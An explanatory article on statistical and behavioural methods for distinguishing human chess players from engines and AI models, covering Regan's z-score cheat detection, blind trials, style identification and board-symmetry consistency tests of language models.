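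A count of moves that match an engine's first choice is weak evidence of cheating. If only one move saves the queen, a beginner and an engine will both play it. Regan started from the principle that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when it is better than the other moves by a wider margin.

### Predicting a player's moves

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, turned this principle into a model. An engine first evaluates the legal moves. Let $\delta_i$ be the number of pawns that move $i$ loses compared with the best move, scaled down when one side is already well ahead. The model then calculates

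$$y_i = e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}, \qquad p_i = p_0^{1/y_i}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $p_0$ is the probability that the player chooses the best move and $p_i$ is the probability of move $i$. The parameter $s$ is the player's sensitivity, and a lower value means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. The parameter $c$ is consistency. According to *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), it governs how often the player makes large mistakes, with a higher value meaning fewer of them.

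Regan and Haworth fitted both parameters to games between players with ratings close to 2700, 2600 and so on down to 1600. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) uses $s = 0.10$ and $c = 0.50$ for a 2500 player. The table compares that player with a weaker one in a position with only three moves. The weaker player's values, $s = 0.15$ and $c = 0.45$, are illustrative and lie near the weak end of the fitted range.

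| Move | 2500 player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 72.8% | 68.1% |
| 0.2 pawns worse | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| 1 pawn worse | 0.06% | 1.8% |

The two players find the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one loses a full pawn about thirty times as often.

### From predictions to a z-score

To test a player, Regan adds up the predicted chances of matching the engine's first choice and compares the total with the actual number of matches:

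$$z = \frac{M - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = r_1 + \dots + r_n, \qquad \sigma^2 = r_1(1-r_1) + \dots + r_n(1-r_n)$$

Here $M$ is the actual number of matches in $n$ positions, and $r_i$ is the predicted chance of a match in position $i$ for someone with the player's rating. The number of matches has expected value $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose an analyst has 250 positions from an 1800 player's tournament, after dropping the openings and the positions that one side is clearly winning. The model predicts a 65% chance that the player's move matches the engine's in 100 of them, 35% in another 100 and 20% in the last 50. The expected total is 110 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7.3. If the player matched the engine 132 times, the z-score is 22/7.3, or about 3.0.

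This calculation treats the moves as independent, but consecutive moves often belong to one plan. *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess* (Regan, 2016) therefore adjusts the margin of error. If the adjustment raised the standard deviation to 8, the z-score would fall to 2.75.

A high z-score shows that a player matched the analyst's engine more often than people with that rating usually do. The engine described earlier, which plays at 1800 because one in ten of its moves is random, would be easy to detect this way. If the analyst used the same engine at the same settings, the two would agree in at least 90% of positions, giving a z-score above 15. But Maia learned to choose moves about as people at a given rating do, so at the right strength it should match the analyst's engine about as often as they do.

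### False alarms

An honest player has about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching a z-score of 3. If an organiser tests 1,000 honest players, there is about a 74% chance that at least one reaches it. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) puts the threshold used in practice at around 4, which an honest player exceeds about once in 32,000 tests.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 tournament performances involve cheating, and 50 of those 100 score above 3. About 135 honest performances will also score above 3, so only 27% of the performances above that threshold involve cheating. Now suppose 20 of the cheating performances score above 4. About three honest ones will too, so accusations at that threshold would be correct about 86% of the time but would miss the other 80 cheating performances.

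The share of cheats also differs between rating levels. In Carlson's raw Lichess data, openly labelled bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76–98% of the data above 3000 and almost none at club level. Not all of these accounts are cheats, but the same z-score is probably much weaker evidence against an 1800 account than against a 3000 one. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, reports a rise in both cheating and unjustified accusations.

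Turk and Polson point out that a cheat could use an engine only in the hardest positions, play slightly worse than usual elsewhere, and finish with a normal overall z-score. They propose measuring whether good moves tend to come just after hard positions. In simulated matches of up to 60 games, their test flagged none of 400 honest players, 46% of moderate cheats and 98% of blatant ones, but almost always missed subtle ones.

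Real cheats may not leave this trace, because a person who asks an engine about a hard position would use the answer at once, while the simulated cheat's accuracy improves one move later. The test limits the chance of ever flagging an honest player to 1%, however long the organiser keeps watching, but that still allows up to ten false alarms on average among 1,000 honest players.

### How human and computer play differ

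Regan and colleagues also found differences between people and engines other than strength. They compared 10,317 games from human tournaments between 2010 and 2012 with games between engines. People made larger errors as a position became more one-sided, whichever side was ahead. The effect was much weaker for engines and almost disappeared when the engine was ahead.

In positions with the same engine evaluation, people also scored 2–3% less when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's, probably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. Engines showed almost no such difference.

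Games involving people also contained more positions with few reasonable moves. The researchers calculated that a 2500 player would be expected to choose the engine's move in 54.5% of positions from games by teams of people using engines, compared with 50.0% of positions from games by engines alone in the same period. People therefore seem to prefer more forcing positions even when they have an engine's advice. These findings come mostly from masters, since only about 6% of the moves were by players rated 2300 or below.

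*Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post by Regan, covers a wider range of players, rated from 1300 to 2800. It describes his work with Tamal Biswas, which considers only positions where the player made a mistake. They measured how deep an engine had to search before it rated the better move above the one played. That depth rose steadily with the player's rating, from near zero for novices to just over ten for the best players, and fell when players were short of time.

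In the 2008 world championship, for example, Kramnik captured a pawn with a knight, and Stockfish rated the capture favorably at search depths of 9 to 14. Only a deeper search found Viswanathan Anand's winning reply several moves later.

Players near 1800 should make many mistakes that an engine exposes at an intermediate depth. An engine that occasionally plays random moves would make many mistakes that even a very shallow search exposes. A program that searches six plies would mostly make mistakes that are exposed by searching slightly deeper than six plies.

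### Blind trials

In blind trials, players try to identify their opponent from the game itself. Gizmodo describes an early "chess Turing test" in which the grandmaster Helmut Pfleger beat a player who was relaying a computer's moves from a hidden radio receiver.

*Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) describes a much more controlled trial. Each of 24 players played eight games with five minutes on the clock, starting from roughly equal positions at move 10. They faced the same human opponent twice and each of three programs twice. Every opponent took about ten seconds per move, so players couldn't use thinking time to tell the human from the programs. The table shows how often the players judged each opponent to be human or an engine.

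| Opponent | Judged human | Judged engine |
|---|---|---|
| Human, rated about 1136 | 34 | 14 |
| Maia, trained on players near 1100 | 33 | 15 |
| Stockfish at level 4 of 20 | 18 | 30 |
| Stockfish at full strength | 12 | 36 |

Overall, 115 of the 192 judgements (60%) were right. The players thought aloud during the games, and used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against the other opponents.

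The Stockfish results partly reflect its strength. The participants' average rating was 1564, and they could reasonably suspect an opponent who beat them easily. Maia and the human opponent had similar ratings, so that comparison is fairer, and the players could hardly tell them apart. But with only 48 games against each, the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points. The human opponent was also a single person, who may not have been typical.

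An informal trial suggests that behaviour other than the moves can help tell people from machines. In *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, a blogger had five people play short games against humans and a version of Maia trained on players rated 1500 to 1600. Their guesses were right 73% of the time. This isn't much better than the two-thirds they would have got right by calling every opponent human, since each participant faced two humans and one bot.

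One participant noticed that an opponent didn't speed up when short of time, but this was because the blogger was entering Maia's moves by hand. Another suspected the program because it played a good tactic and then allowed a simple checkmate. A third took a similar mistake as a sign of a human opponent.

A verdict of "human" is weak evidence that an opponent is human. In the trial by Eisma and colleagues, players judged the human opponent to be human 1.9 times as often as the weakened Stockfish, and almost exactly as often as Maia. In the earlier odds calculation, that verdict would nearly double the odds that the opponent was human rather than the weakened Stockfish, but would barely change the odds that it was human rather than Maia.

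When judges can't tell a program from a person in the games they played, statistics from thousands of moves may still reveal a difference. Passing a blind trial also doesn't show that the program chooses its moves as a person does, since a table of a real player's stored replies would pass too. Failing one doesn't prove that a player isn't human, because judges took the human opponent for an engine in 14 of 48 games.

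### Identifying individual players

Programs can find differences in style by comparing many games. Carlson cites a 2021 study in which a neural network learned to summarise a player's games as a list of numbers, and then recognised the same player from other games with high accuracy. Programs can also learn to predict a particular player's moves. Retraining Maia for one player improved its move matching by 4 to 5 percentage points, but needed at least 5,000 of that player's games. A newer method, Maia4All, adapts to an individual from about 20 games.

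Sogliuzzo and colleagues also used their measure of board changes to compare the 16 champions with one another. Two sets of games by the same champion differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different champions differed by at least 0.101, so the measure separated every pair of champions. Some of the difference between champions may come from the openings popular in each one's time.

The programs tuned to imitate these champions could still be told apart from them. Even the closest imitation, of Bent Larsen, was 0.077 from Larsen himself, further than any champion was from his own other games. A program can therefore resemble human players in general without matching any individual's style.

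A player's style can also help detect cheating. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) suggests comparing suspicious moves with a model of the player's own earlier games as well as with a general model of human play. But a change in style could also mean that the player has learned a new opening or lent the account to a friend.

### Equivalent boards

Another kind of test needs no human games for comparison. Some changes to a chess position leave the game essentially the same, so a player should give both versions the same evaluation. If $v(s)$ is the evaluation of position $s$ for the side to move, and $T$ is such a change, then

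$$v(T(s)) = v(s)$$

If the two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know the right evaluation, so the check is useful for programs stronger than any human judge.

The rules limit which changes are possible:

- **Swapping colours** works in every position. The tester flips the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece and gives the move to the other side. Pawns still advance towards the far side, and castling rights carry over.
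- **Mirroring left and right** works only if neither side can still castle. It moves a king from e1 to d1, and the rules don't allow castling from there.
- **Rotating by 90 degrees** also requires a board without pawns, because they would otherwise have to advance sideways.

A program that searches every move to a fixed depth and counts material passes these consistency checks automatically, because the changes to the position alter neither the piece values nor the legal continuations. A neural network may have to learn from examples that the positions are equivalent. Kings usually start on the e-file and often castle to the g-file, so ordinary training games contain many more examples of some arrangements than of their mirror images.

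Language models have done poorly on consistency checks. *Can LLMs like ChatGPT Understand Chess?*, a Lichess blog post, describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues that used positions reached by random moves. When the researchers rotated pawnless positions by 90 degrees, GPT-5.1 without its thinking mode changed its evaluation by about 25 pawns on average. Models from Kimi and DeepSeek were the most consistent.

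An average of 25 pawns may exaggerate the problem, because a single difference can equal a hundred pawns if the model reports a forced checkmate on one board and misses it on the other. Language models may also be worse at giving numerical evaluations than at choosing moves. In a study described in the same post, GPT-5 with thinking scored 97% on questions about the rules and 77% on short tactics, but chose the right evaluation from five options only about 40% of the time. It would be fairer to ask the model for a move on each board and check whether the two moves correspond.

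The post also describes a 2026 study of unfamiliar positions by Pleiss and colleagues. They tested GPT models on common opening positions, on positions reached from these by ten random moves, and on boards with up to ten randomly placed pieces per side. Without reasoning, the models made legal moves only about a quarter of the time on the random boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made almost no illegal moves but still lost an average of 2.99 pawns per move on those boards.

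Pleiss and colleagues conclude that larger models of the same kind are unlikely to fix this. The large gain from reasoning casts doubt on that, and stronger models have appeared since. The loss is also hard to interpret without human results, because random boards contain many undefended pieces and sudden checkmates, and an 1800 player might show a large loss on them too.

### Testing an unknown player rated 1800

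To combine these tests on an unknown player rated 1800, testers should first match its strength to that of a human comparison group, using the same opponents and time limits. Otherwise the results will partly measure strength, as they did with full-strength Stockfish in the blind trial. About 150 to 200 games against equal opponents are enough to estimate a rating to within about 50 points.

The table gives predictions for three kinds of player at that strength. The text-trained model is a language model without a separate chess engine.

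| Test | Human-like player | Shallow search program | Text-trained model | Sense of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move matching | Agrees with Maia-3's predictions about as often as real 1800 players do | Agrees less often | Agrees nearly as often in common positions | Human error pattern |
| Errors by difficulty | Errs more as safe moves become scarcer | Errs mainly just beyond its search depth | Errs in some simple positions if they look unusual | Human error pattern |
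| Time use | Slows down when more thought could change the move | Takes longer when there are more continuations to search | Varies little, unless it writes out its reasoning | Human process |
| Unfamiliar positions | Plays worse, but almost always legally | Keeps its strength and always plays legally | Plays much worse, with more illegal moves | Board tracking and shared concepts |
| Recall of random boards | Remembers far fewer pieces than on normal boards | Remembers every board perfectly | Copies a FEN well, but reconstructs random games less accurately than normal ones | Board tracking and shared concepts |
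| Consistency | Usually chooses the equivalent move, perhaps more slowly | Gives equivalent boards the same evaluation | Gives some equivalent boards different evaluations | Board tracking and shared concepts |

When testers measure how often a program's moves match human moves, they can leave out memorised openings and time scrambles, as CSSLab (2020), which developed Maia, did. A match rate well above that of real 1800 players is suspicious, since people don't always choose the most popular move.

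Comparing how often players blunder at a given level of difficulty can distinguish people from engines using few positions. In the earlier endgame example, where nine in ten legal moves were blunders, amateurs blundered about 38% of the time and the engine that played one random move in ten about 9%. Over 100 such positions, the expected totals are 38 and 9 blunders, with standard deviations of about 5 and 3, so the two players would almost never have similar totals.

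Timing is easier to fake. Allie already imitates human pauses, so human-like timing is weak evidence of a human thought process. A program that only imitates pauses would play equally well with less time, so testers could instead vary the time available and see whether the player's moves change as people's do.

Unfamiliar positions should include some that an adversary has chosen, since random ones might never expose a weakness like KataGo's with rings of stones. In the recall test, a text-trained model should receive only the moves and have to work out where the pieces are, because a program that still has the text of the position can copy it.

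The consistency test can reveal a missing concept, but passing it doesn't show that a player is human-like. The shallow search program should do better on the test than people, even though it counts only material.

Finally, human players rated about 1800 should also take every test. If each test wrongly rejects 5% of them and the results are independent, about 26% would fail at least one of the six, so a single failure would be poor evidence that the unknown player is a machine.
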